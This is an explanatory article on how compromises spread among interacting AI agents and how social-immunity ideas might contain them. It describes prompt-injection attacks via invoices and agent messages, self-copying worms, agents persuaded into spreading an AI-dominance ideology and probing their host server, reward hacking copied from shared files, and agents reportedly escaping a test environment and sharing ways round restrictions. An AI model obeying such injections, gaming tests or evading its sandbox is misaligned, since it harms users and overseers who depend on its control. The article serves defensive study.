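# Containing compromised members in populations of interacting AI agents

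## What a compromised agent is, and what social immunity means

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code editor, keeps files or a memory, and exchanges messages with other agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent repeatedly acts, looks at the result and revises its plan, and that a human checks on it far less often than it acts. Many organisations now run agents in groups, where an attacker who takes over one agent can use it to reach the others.

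A company might have two agents. The mail agent reads whatever arrives from outside and passes on invoices. The payment agent can move money and accepts requests only from inside the company. A criminal sends an invoice with a line of invisible text telling any machine that reads it to describe the supplier as approved and request payment today. The mail agent follows this instruction and writes to the payment agent. The payment agent, which the criminal never contacted, pays because the message looks like a routine request from inside the company.

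The company is invented, but this kind of attack is real. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that the email security firm Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The attackers sent fake invoices for about $88,000, mostly addressed to financial controllers, and hid instructions for email-reading agents in tiny white text that a person would not notice. Earlier that month, Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported a similar discovery by the security company Barracuda.

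The invisible line is a *prompt injection*, meaning instructions hidden in content an agent reads, which the agent then follows instead of its user's. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that some researchers call an injection direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the attacker has planted it in third-party data such as an email or a web page. Indirect injection is the main concern in a group of agents, because an agent picks it up during ordinary work for an innocent user.

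The *payload* is the text or image that carries the harmful instructions from agent to agent. A *compromised agent* is one whose behaviour now follows an attacker's instructions, or a harmful strategy taken from another agent. A *hop* is the spread of a compromise from one agent to the next. In the example, the mail agent is clearly compromised, but the payment agent may not be. If it paid because another agent gave it false information, it was still serving its owner. A hop has taken place only if the payment agent itself begins to follow the criminal's instructions. A single compromised agent can therefore do serious damage without a hop, so the number of compromised agents does not measure the harm.

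### Why models take data for instructions

A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's request, the email it has just opened, and its own earlier reasoning as one continuous stream of text. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) expresses this as y = F(q, C), where y is the agent's next use of a tool, F is the model, q is the user's request, and C is the outside content. The user is trusted and the suppliers of C are not, yet the same model reads both. The paper calls such an agent "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it has no aim of its own against the user and goes wrong by misreading part of C as guidance.

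Developers try to keep q and C apart with tags that label each stretch of text by role, such as the user's words or a tool's output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined models' internal activity to see whether the tags work. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell which tag was used. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the trace left by the tags. They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. The model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's words.

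The model identified the speaker by the style of the text. The gardening conversation is a case study of one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the same pattern appeared in other models, and the degree of confusion, measured before the model generated any output, predicted whether an attack would succeed. This explains why a model can treat a line in an invoice as a user's request if it is phrased like one. Recent models ignore most crude injections, but Ye and colleagues argue that they do so largely by recognising familiar attacks, which helps little against unfamiliar ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also doubt that training or filters can ever guarantee that a general-purpose agent will resist injections.

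### Why a colleague's message gets through

Most organisations place their defences where outside content enters the system, but messages between agents start inside it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* lists fourteen routes of attack on a multi-agent system. Four run through messages between agents and three through the orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, so half of these routes bypass a filter on outside content.

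*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that sub-agents typically carry out an orchestrator's instructions without verifying them. The attacker needs no access to the internal channels because the compromised agent sends the messages. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a harmful command when a peer agent requested it. Those models date from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for current ones.

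A case at Google shows the mechanism in working software. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) examined the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. One agent in the repository sorted contributions from anyone on the internet and had few powers. A second agent had more powers, and only trusted project members could start it, by writing a comment. But the first agent posted its comments from an account with trusted-member status, so an outsider who got it to post the right comment could start the second. Lisichkin demonstrated this in a replica of the repository. Google has since fixed the weakness, and pointed out that a human still had to approve any change to the code.

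Lisichkin's employer, Pillar Security, calls this the first practical case of one agent being used to attack another in a production environment. Nine months earlier, The Hacker News (2025) had reported a similar attack in ServiceNow's business software, where agents can discover and recruit one another. AppOmni, the security company that found the problem, says the attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection features switched on. AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello called it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" rather than a bug in the AI. That is arguably worse than a bug, because people are less likely to look for a fix.

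### Hijacked, persuaded, or copying a fault

The research on these problems often runs together three kinds of compromise.

A *hijacked* agent, like the mail agent, follows instructions that an attacker injected into text it read. A defender may be able to find and delete those instructions.

A *persuaded* agent has taken up a goal or belief from another agent through open conversation. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from attacks in which the architecture copies the text, for example when a shared memory stores an incoming message word for word and serves it to the next agent. A persuaded agent restates the idea in its own words, writes it into its own memory file and argues for it to others, so deleting the original message would not remove the idea.

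The remaining kind begins when an agent goes wrong without an attacker and others copy it. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that marks a task as complete without having solved it. A second agent that reads the task list may conclude that this is how tasks get closed. The bad example may contain no payload in the usual sense, in which case a filter that searches for hidden instructions would find nothing.

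The distinction affects what an experiment can prove. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that harmful ideas could arise among agents without anyone designing them, but in their experiments they wrote the idea into the first agent's standing instructions, after an automated search for wordings that spread well. Their experiments therefore test how the idea spreads by persuasion once one agent has it, but not how often such an idea would appear unaided. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, use "faulty" for agents that are incompetent, unavailable, misconfigured, compromised or malicious. That is reasonable if the aim is to get work done whatever the cause of the trouble, but less useful for deciding whether an agent needs cleaning, better instructions or a different owner.

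### Who is in the population, and who can defend it

The easiest population to defend is a small team under one owner. In one set-up from Papadopoulos and colleagues, six agents share a programming job, a set of files and direct messaging. In teams like this, only a few agents deal with the outside world, so an attacker has to reach the agents with greater powers through those few. The owner writes every agent's instructions, sets its permissions, can read all the logs and can stop the whole team at once. The owner can also order the healthy agents to watch each other.

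Parallel runs are a less obvious case. An operator may start hundreds of copies of an agent on separate tasks without intending them to interact, but they can still affect each other through a note in shared storage or a comment in a common code base. That is enough to make them a multi-agent system according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025), which includes agents that interact "by modifying shared environments". The operator has as much control here as the owner of a team, but less reason to look for interactions, because nobody designed the *topology*, the pattern of who can communicate with whom. The individual runs are poorly placed to defend against a compromised peer, because they have no list of peers and may not know that any exist.

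In open networks, agents act for different owners whose interests partly conflict. Chugh and colleagues studied a mild example, in which the agents of a professor and several students arrange meetings. One of their faulty agents falsely told another that an appointment had been cancelled. The lie worked every time when all the agents ran on GPT-5.4. It worked in 20 to 30% of runs when one of those two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers had refined their attack using the all-GPT group, so the gap may be weak evidence of a difference between the models. Some agents gave up the appointment even after noting that nobody had verified the cancellation.

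No one in such a network can inspect or repair every member. Each owner controls one agent, and the messaging platform's operator can check identities, enforce rules of conversation and keep records. Chugh and colleagues want shared infrastructure to block invalid messages where possible, help agents recognise the ones that get through, and support later investigations, with consequences for offenders.

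In one of their configurations with honest agents, a single student's agent and the professor's exchanged 162 messages on average to schedule a meeting that needed only a few, mostly because they kept acknowledging each other's acknowledgements. Since healthy agents already behave strangely, a monitor that treats strange behavior as evidence of compromise will produce many *false positives*, healthy agents judged to be compromised.

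### Social immunity

Ants, bees and termites have faced a version of this problem for much longer. The review *Social Immunity* (Cremer, Armitage and Schmid-Hempel, 2007) describes how insect colonies have defences that depend on members cooperating, in addition to each member's own immune system. Some of these defences run all the time and others start when a parasite appears. Together they make it harder for parasites to enter the nest, establish themselves and spread. Biologists still disagree about how broadly to define the term "social immunity". Here it means disease defences that group members carry out together.

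Colonies need such defences because nestmates are in constant contact in a confined space. As *Defensive behavior is linked to altered surface chemistry following infection* points out, they are also close relatives, so a pathogen that can overcome one of them is well equipped to overcome the next. Populations of agents can be even more uniform, since hundreds of them may be copies of one model with identical weaknesses. *Analogies in the evolution of individual and social immunity* (2009) compares the layered defences of a colony to those of a body. Both have defences at the border, followed by defences against spread among the workers or cells. Agent systems that filter incoming mail but trust everything inside have no defences against spread among their agents.

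Insect colonies and agent populations have four tasks in common:

- **Detect.** Healthy members have to recognise a sick or compromised one. Many social animals do it by changes in appearance, behaviour or smell, as *Destructive disinfection of infected brood prevents systemic disease spread in ant colonies* recounts. Such a change is a *cue* if it is merely a by-product of the illness.
- **Report.** The affected member may give itself away by a *signal*, a trait or act that exists because it informs others. It may also have reasons to hide, since a sick animal that others recognise can lose their company.
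- **Isolate.** Ants rearrange their contacts, separate contaminated workers and destroy infected brood, to take the examples in *Pathogen-specific social immunity is associated with erosion of individual immune function*. For agents, *isolation* means cutting contacts, permissions or both while someone examines, cleans or replaces the agent.
- **Immunise.** Insects lack the cells behind vaccination in humans, but *Immunity in Society* describes individuals that respond better to a microbe on second exposure, and parents whose exposure changes how their offspring cope. A designer can retrain agents or change their instructions.

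Evolution shaped the ants' defences but not those of AI agents, and this difference affects every comparison between the two. In *A new narrative for social immunity research in termites*, Goes, Cole and colleagues (2026) use Hamilton's rule, rB > C, which says that evolution favours helping a relative when the benefit B to the relative, multiplied by their relatedness r, exceeds the cost C to the helper. They expect workers that cannot reproduce to protect the colony unconditionally, because these workers have little to lose, and termites that may still have offspring to help more selectively.

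Designers choose the agents' defences, so those defences do not depend on r. Designers can require an agent to report itself however much this harms it, or remove abilities that no insect could live without. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that must fix its list of actions before it opens any untrusted data. If told to send today's schedule to the boss, it commits to reading the calendar and writing one email. An injection in the calendar cannot add a third action, but it can still change the text of the email. That may be tolerable for a lone assistant, but if another agent reads the boss's mail, the altered text can carry an attack to that agent.

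Attackers also adapt to whatever defence the designers choose. Pathogens adapt by selection over generations, but a human attacker can study a defence and rewrite the attack the same day. The replica of Google's sorting agent at first ignored Lisichkin's injections because it was instructed to follow the project's contributor guidelines. He read the guidelines and reworded the request to look like a step they required, and the agent complied. A defence borrowed from ants must therefore be tested separately against people who know how it works and are trying to get round it.

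## How a compromise passes from one agent to another

A complete hop has four steps. The second agent comes across the payload (exposure), begins to act on it (adoption), saves it somewhere that outlasts the current conversation (storage), and passes it to a third agent (retransmission). Storage matters because many agents lose their conversation when a session ends and start again from their files.

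Papadopoulos and colleagues print the record of one such meeting, in which no step required a software flaw. Two agents, Coral and Quake, could message each other but had separate computers. Coral no longer had its last conversation, but a file it loaded at every start contained instructions to keep a text file advertising a cryptocurrency and to offer other agents the same arrangement. Coral described the arrangement to Quake. Quake warned that it would refuse anything deceptive or manipulative, read the full text, and judged it harmless. It then created the advertisement and copied the text into its own start-up file. At its next start, Quake would read that text as part of its own instructions.

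Exposure and adoption are easy to confuse when counting compromised agents. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that a message or shared file may carry an unsafe plan to many agents, but only some will follow it. Counting every agent that read the plan therefore overstates the spread, while counting only harmful acts may understate it, since an agent can store the plan and not act on it until later.

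Researchers built the first self-copying attacks on language models in 2024. One of them, Morris II, was named after the 1988 internet worm and spread from one user's email assistant to another's. According to Elgan, in *Researchers develop malicious AI 'worm' targeting generative AI systems*, its makers tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA. *Agent Smith* used an image that spread through a simulated population as agents talked in pairs. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, used only text. Their payload took over all 20 agents in a simulated town in about six rounds of conversation when it also inflated the score that decided which memories an agent recalled. Otherwise, the compromise soon died out.

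### Copying into emails and files

Self-copying injections still work on some models from 2026, at least in simulation. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again, and OpenAI uses the results to train its products. In a post published on September 25, 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-Red had found injections that made an agent carry out a harmful task and also copy the injection into whatever it sent or saved (reported in Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*).

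In one example, an agent replied to an email and included the whole original message, which contained the injection. In another, an agent deleted a folder of reports and then wrote the attack into a file. In a third, an agent removed a security scan from a software build. Most of these agents ran on experimental versions of GPT-5.4-mini, but a longer attack through the workplace chat program Slack used GPT-5.5.

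The examples cover exposure, adoption and copying, but no second agent reads the copy and obeys it, so the chance of a complete hop from one agent to another remains unknown. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tools. It has made self-copying an explicit objective in GPT-Red's training so that future models learn to resist it.

### Persuasion in a team of six

*Mind Viruses* reports the fullest experiments on complete hops. The paper uses its title to mean ideas or goals that lead the agents who adopt them to pass them on. The first experiment used the six-agent programming team. One agent started with an ideology and the aim of spreading it, and could only send direct messages. The other five did the programming and kept private memory files. After each agent had run for 30 turns, the researchers warned the five that their context was about to disappear and let them write final notes.

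Another model scored each agent's notes from 0 to 3. An agent counted as converted only if it scored 3, which required notes that clearly argued for the ideology. Because an agent had to both adopt the ideology and record it, the test can miss one that adopted it but wrote nothing down. DeepSeek V3.2 seems to have adopted one of the ideologies without recording it, mainly because it used its memory file poorly.

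Papadopoulos and colleagues tested two mostly benign causes (whale welfare and AI welfare) and two harmful ones (world dominance by a single country and AI dominance over humans). The benign causes spread in nearly every model. AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

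A team of Claude Haiku agents that took up the whale cause started writing software to translate whale calls. Gemini agents that took up AI dominance abandoned their work, wrote manifestos into shared files and set up scripts to keep the message in place. In one of 20 runs they even probed the cloud server that hosted them. They also often discussed converting or "purging" agents that had not joined, sometimes in exchanges between two agents that had both started out uncompromised.

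The team experiment compared two topologies. In the fully connected one, the first agent could write to all five others. In the separate one, it could write to only one colleague, who could reach the remaining four. Far fewer agents adopted the ideology in the separate topology, because the colleague in the middle usually failed to convert the rest. High adoption in the connected team may therefore come largely from the first agent converting the others directly. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the separate topology, because the researchers had selected wordings that worked in the connected team, where success depended little on converted agents passing the ideology on.

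### A chain of strangers

The second experiment tested repeated hops directly. Each session paired an agent that carried the payload with a clean one. After ten turns each, both agents lost their conversation and kept only their files. Every agent began with an empty memory file and a start-up file, whose contents the software inserts into the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model reads before anything else. The set-up imitates OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, in which an agent can edit its own start-up file.

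After each round, the researchers paired the new carriers with fresh agents and recorded the share of fresh agents that took up the payload. If that share is p, the number of carriers can grow when each carrier meets more than 1/p others.

Ideologies from the team experiment did badly when passed along a chain of agents. Two failed at the first meeting, and the whale cause lasted only a few hops. The other three survived all ten hops but lost much of their content. When the researchers evolved new wordings on the chain, some kept their ideology largely intact, while others drifted as each agent restated them. A claim about American dominance turned into the observation that agents depend on the Linux computers they run on. An argument for AI rights became a custom of treating the next agent as a real mind.

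Agents that carried faded versions of the ideology passed them on just as often as before. By then they were spreading little except the practice of passing something on, so a monitor that searched their messages for the original ideology would have missed these agents.

Payloads that asked for a concrete action persisted better across hops. Four of these spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash: create the cryptocurrency advertisement, secretly alter a programming tool so that it marks files, delete a user's files, and run an installation script from an unknown source. After a small drop at the second hop, their rates stayed roughly level, mostly because agents copied the texts word for word instead of retelling them. In longer runs of 20 hops, some altered versions appeared, and a few spread better than the original. A payload meant to leak secrets never spread on Claude Haiku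 4.5 but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

A model's general ability did not predict its resistance. GPT-5.4 had been immune to AI dominance in the team, but it took up the action payloads about as readily as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune. Even when the researchers planted the payload in its start-up file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. The researchers had developed the payloads against Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which gave other models an advantage in this comparison, but they also tried to develop payloads specifically against Sonnet 4.6 and failed.

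Agents with no task and an undefined role were the easiest to compromise. Having a task helped mainly because it distracted carriers, which would find the files of an unfinished project, go back to work and not spread the payload. A short warning in the start-up file about self-spreading ideas stopped the action payloads completely.

### Why the start-up file matters

Most carriers in the chain saved the payload in their start-up file, but 12% saved it elsewhere. Carriers that used the start-up file passed the payload on in 55% of attempts, while the others did so in 17%.

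The gap comes mostly from carriers that never raised the subject, which happened in 68% of attempts when the payload was in another file and 23% when it was in the start-up file. A carrier that starts a session with no memory of the previous one may not open an ordinary file, or may not treat its contents as an instruction. Among carriers that did try, these figures imply much closer success rates of about 71% and 55%.

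The agents chose where to save the payload, so some of the difference may reflect how far each had accepted it. An agent with doubts might well put the text in a side file. Still, Papadopoulos and colleagues have good reason to consider a file especially dangerous if an agent can edit it and its contents then become part of the agent's instructions.

### What sub-agents inherit

An agent can also create sub-agents to do parts of its work. If the software copies the parent's context into each new sub-agent, a payload in that context can reach the sub-agent without anyone sending it.

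Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, showed in OpenClaw that a sub-agent can inherit a compromise from the agent that creates it. They told a main agent to read out a certain file whenever it saw the word "popcorn". They then had it create a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history, and gave the sub-agent no instructions about the file. The sub-agent still read out the file when it received a message containing "popcorn".

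The rule was harmless, but an injection in the parent's context could travel the same way. With full copying, a payload in the top agent reaches every agent descended from it, though an agent counts as compromised only if it acts on the payload. Cai and colleagues report that their attacks also worked with models from five other vendors, but they did not measure how often.

Copying also makes a compromise harder to clean up. When a parent agent creates a child, the child receives a snapshot of the parent's memory. If that snapshot contains the payload, deleting the payload from the parent later leaves the child's copy intact, and the child may go on following it. Cai and colleagues derive this from their formal model of such systems. Their practical test was of a related fault, in which a main agent certified a shared file as safe while a sub-agent was changing it.

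Two other open-source programs, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each sub-agent from a prompt written for its role. A payload then reaches the sub-agent only if the parent puts it in that prompt. Cai and colleagues attribute this protection to the programs having fewer features, not to deliberate security design, so it could disappear as the programs gain features.

### Taking over unfinished work

An agent may also inherit a job that has already gone wrong. Wu and colleagues at Tencent built the benchmark RogueHandoff-20 to test what agents do in this position. Its 20 scenarios include releasing software, handling medical messages and paying refunds. In each, the agent has two tools for inspecting the situation, a third that commits a forbidden act, and a fourth that resolves the matter safely.

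The researchers gave a harmful request to a Qwen model with weakened safeguards. The model inspected the situation and called the harmful tool, but the researchers froze the record before the call took effect. They then gave this record to the agent under test as its own recent history, with the message "Continue". A log outside the agent's control showed whether it committed the act. For comparison, each agent also did a legitimate version of the task, and separately received the harmful request with no history.

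| Model | Harm on the legitimate task | Harm after a direct request | Harm after inheriting the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Harm rose from 0–5% on legitimate tasks to 40–95% after the agents inherited the record. Part of that rise is not due to inheritance, because some of these models readily obey a harmful request made directly. The last two columns give a fairer comparison, in which inheriting the record added 30 to 45 percentage points for three of the models and five points for Qwen. Qwen's increase is a net change of one scenario in 20, which could easily be chance.

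Wu and colleagues also cut the record short to see which part of it had this effect. DeepSeek V4 Flash committed no forbidden acts after seeing a quarter, half or three quarters of the record, but did so in 85% of cases after seeing all of it. GLM-5.3 Flash committed them after six of the 22 shortened records that ended in a complete tool call, and after none of the 38 that broke off in the middle of text or reasoning. Inheriting an action that is ready to be carried out seems more dangerous than inheriting a plan. DeepSeek's zeros don't show that it recovered, because it resolved none of those cases safely and instead ran out of time or left the matter open.

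The constructed records limit what the benchmark can show. One model wrote all of them in response to harmful requests, so they don't show how often agents go wrong unprompted, and real failures might be less convincing. The agents also received the record as their own history, which may influence them more than a message from another agent would. No agent in the experiment found another agent or passed anything on. The low figures for legitimate tasks are uncertain because each model attempted each scenario only once, and zero harmful acts in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

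### Cheating through a shared record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied misconduct that agents can pick up from a team's ordinary records, without anyone asking for something harmful as in RogueHandoff-20. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

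Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in this file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the 17 experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the file was still empty and gave them no bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to a single sentence that promised teams acceptance for any code that passed the tests they could see. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team members who were not given it.

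Rejecting a cheat reduced copying, but most agents still copied a cheat that the file marked as rejected. When the file showed the cheat as accepted but also recorded that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated.

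Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why they copied accepted cheats more often than identical rejected ones. Agents can also learn from the file how to get past the faulty test, even from a rejected cheat. Both explanations are probably correct. If the second is important, the obvious remedy is to remove rejected cheats from the file, but nobody has tested this yet.

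A warning from an honest agent helped most when it came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the file did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% if the file showed that it had.

The habit of cheating was strong within a conversation but weakened when a new agent took over. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, with an empty file, in 70% of cases, against 32% for agents without that experience. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The agents in *Mind Viruses* wrote instructions to their future selves, but the notes in Vaid's experiment carried over little of the habit, which was stored mostly in the shared file.

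Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. No submission carried an acceptance label. On the first problem, where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying may not explain all of this, because a separate experiment found that seeing honest colleagues fail the test also led some agents to cheat. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a planted cheater does not always cause cheating to spread.

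Results also differed sharply between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The models may rank differently in other settings. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Public boards

A payload on a public board can reach many agents, but persuading them there appears to be harder. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tried to develop posts that would spread on it. Some posts compromised the first agent that read them, but in extensive searches the researchers found none that also compromised a second agent through the first one's reposts, even when the payload was harmless and the agents had no defined role. Agents were warier of posts than of direct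 messages. Those that did repost mixed the payload with the philosophical themes of the surrounding posts, until little of it remained.

The researchers had one modest success, using conventional malware. The post persuaded an agent to run an installation script, which overwrote the agent's start-up file. The attack worked on about 60% of Gemini 3 Flash agents and 5% of GPT-5.4 agents, while Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted it. Because the script did the copying, nothing was lost through agents retelling the message, but the researchers tested only a single hop.

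They also searched the real Moltbook, using about 1.4 million posts collected up to March 18, 2026. After removing a large spam campaign, they used keywords and then a language model to pick out around 2,000 posts that tried to make other agents repeat something. In nearly every case, one or a few accounts produced most of the traffic. The most prominent attempt depended on seven accounts that posted in sync, and the few independent agents that joined in stopped soon after those accounts did. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer, perhaps because people found it amusing and told their agents about it. The search covered only open requests to spread a message, so it could have missed subtler influence.

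In two incidents, message boards nevertheless connected very large numbers of OpenAI's own agents, with no outside attacker involved. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped from their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion lasted about four and a half days, according to Cross. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, counted roughly 1,200 participants on an unauthorised message board and about 700 agents in the attack, in an investigation cited by Wu and colleagues. OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that used improper strategies to solve difficult tasks.

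The other incident took place on DSEWiki, a public website. Its edit histories contain about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents exchanged answers to their tasks and ways to get around their restrictions.

It is unclear how the agents first converged on these boards. They may have learned of the boards through a hidden connection between their test environments, but they may also have received the same hints in their tasks, found the boards independently, or read about them on the public web.

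Wu and colleagues examined publicly available systems for testing agents to see whether hidden connections are plausible. In one, mini-SWE-agent, the default settings place supposedly separate test runs on the same network, and the researchers passed three random markers from one run to another. A second system, Harbor, blocked the same attempt by giving each run its own network. The researchers supplied the other run's address themselves and used no AI model, so they established that a path was open in mini-SWE-agent, but not that an agent would find it.

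## When one compromised agent starts an outbreak

How far an outbreak spreads from one compromised agent depends on how many other agents that agent contacts, how often a contact compromises the other agent, and how long the compromised agent stays active. The *reproduction number*, R, combines these factors into the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. An outbreak can grow if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

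### From contacts to a deadline

Suppose a compromised agent contacts k clean agents in each cycle of work and compromises each of them with probability p, until its owner isolates it after T cycles. It makes k × T contacts and a share p of them succeed, so

R = k × p × T

If k = 5, p = 0.1 and isolation takes four cycles, then R = 2, and one compromised agent leads on average to two more, then four, then eight. If isolation takes only one cycle, R falls to 0.5, and the expected total, counting the first agent, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − R) = 2 agents.

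R stays below 1 as long as T < 1/(k × p). In the example, the owner has less than two cycles to notice the compromise, decide what to do and cut the agent off. If the agents contact twice as many others, the deadline halves.

Aiming just inside the deadline is risky. At R = 0.9, the expected total is already ten agents, and if p turns out to be 0.12 instead of 0.1, R rises to 1.08.

Because R is an average, luck also matters. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, treat the early spread as a *branching process*, in which every compromised agent independently starts its own line of further cases. If each makes n contacts, the chance x that the whole outbreak dies out is the smallest solution of

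x = (1 − p + px)ⁿ

The outbreak ends only if each of the n contacts either fails, with probability 1 − p, or succeeds but starts a line that itself dies out, with probability px. With 20 contacts at p = 0.1, the R = 2 case above, x is about 0.18. Nearly one outbreak in five would end by itself even though the system is well above the threshold, so an operator who has seen one compromise die out has learned little about R.

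### When cleaned agents can relapse

The branching process describes spread only while nearly all agents are clean. Later, many contacts reach agents that already carry the payload, and agents that have lost it can pick it up again. *Agent Smith* (2024), the study of an image that spread as agents talked in pairs, used an equation that allows for both. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, which proposes a cure that spreads like the attack, state it as

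dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr

Here r is the share of agents that are compromised, and t is the number of conversation rounds. β is the probability that a compromised agent passes the payload to a clean partner. γ is the probability that a compromised agent recovers in a given round, for example because newer items push the image out of its limited memory.

The factor of one half comes from how the agents are paired. In each round, the simulation randomly divides the N agents into N/2 pairs, each with a questioner and a responder, and the image passes only from questioner to responder. The chance that a pair has a compromised questioner and a clean responder is r(1 − r), so the expected number of new cases is βr(1 − r)N/2. Dividing by N gives the first term of the equation.

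When r is very small, 1 − r is close to 1 and the equation becomes dr/dt ≈ (β/2 − γ)r. The compromised share therefore grows if β > 2γ and shrinks if β < 2γ. This is the same threshold as before, because a compromised agent asks the questions in half of its rounds, succeeds with probability β, and stays compromised for 1/γ rounds on average, which gives R = β/(2γ).

Above the threshold, growth stops when new cases balance recoveries. Setting dr/dt to zero and dividing by r gives β(1 − r)/2 = γ, so the steady share is

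r = 1 − 2γ/β

Suppose β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. Then R = 4, and the population settles with 75% of its agents compromised. Individual agents continue to recover and relapse, so the compromised group keeps changing. Either doubling γ to 0.2 or halving β to 0.4 reduces the steady share to 50%. With β at 0.8, the attack disappears only when γ reaches 0.4.

A large population offers little protection. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the compromised share initially doubles about every 2.3 rounds. Starting from one agent, the attack takes about 22 rounds to reach half its steady share in a population of a thousand, and about 45 rounds in a population of a million.

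### A projection for 40,000 agents

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied a similar model to agents running on OpenClaw. They built a self-copying attack and tested it in 2,250 trials on five language models. A trial counted as a success only if the payload entered the victim's start-up file, ran after a restart, and went out again in the victim's later messages. Success rates ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. These rates are better estimates of p than the results of ordinary injection tests, which do not check whether the victim passes the payload on.

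Zhang and colleagues projected an outbreak in a population of 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per cycle. They assumed that owners clean 5% of the compromised agents per cycle, for instance by resetting their files. Under these assumptions, one compromised agent compromises between 2.0 and 4.2 others in its first cycle, and the compromised share of the population levels off at 95 to 97%, depending on the model. Even if owners clean half of the compromised agents every cycle, the share levels off at 37 to 58%.

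From this, Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleaning cannot prevent a widespread compromise. But their assumptions also imply how much cleaning would be enough, a figure they do not give. If one agent compromises two others during a cycle, there are three at the end of it, and the owners must clean at least two of the three to stop the number growing. In general, the share to clean per cycle is

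1 − 1/(1 + k × success)

If each agent has five contacts, owners would have to clean 67% of compromised agents per cycle for the most resistant model and 81% for the least resistant. These figures are calculated from the paper's assumptions, not measured. At the average success rate of 63%, reducing each agent's contacts from five to one would lower the required share from 76% to 39%.

Whether owners could clean two thirds of compromised agents per cycle depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the projection does not specify. People checking agents by hand could not do it if a cycle takes a minute, but software that inspects start-up files more often than the agents exchange messages perhaps could. The conclusion that cleaning must fail therefore seems too strong.

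The projection probably overstates how fast an outbreak would spread. Zhang and colleagues tested agents in quiet channels, with up to eight turns per attempt and up to three attempts per victim. They expect slower spread in real channels, where other messages distract the agent and people may notice a strange request.

### Reproduction numbers measured in shared files

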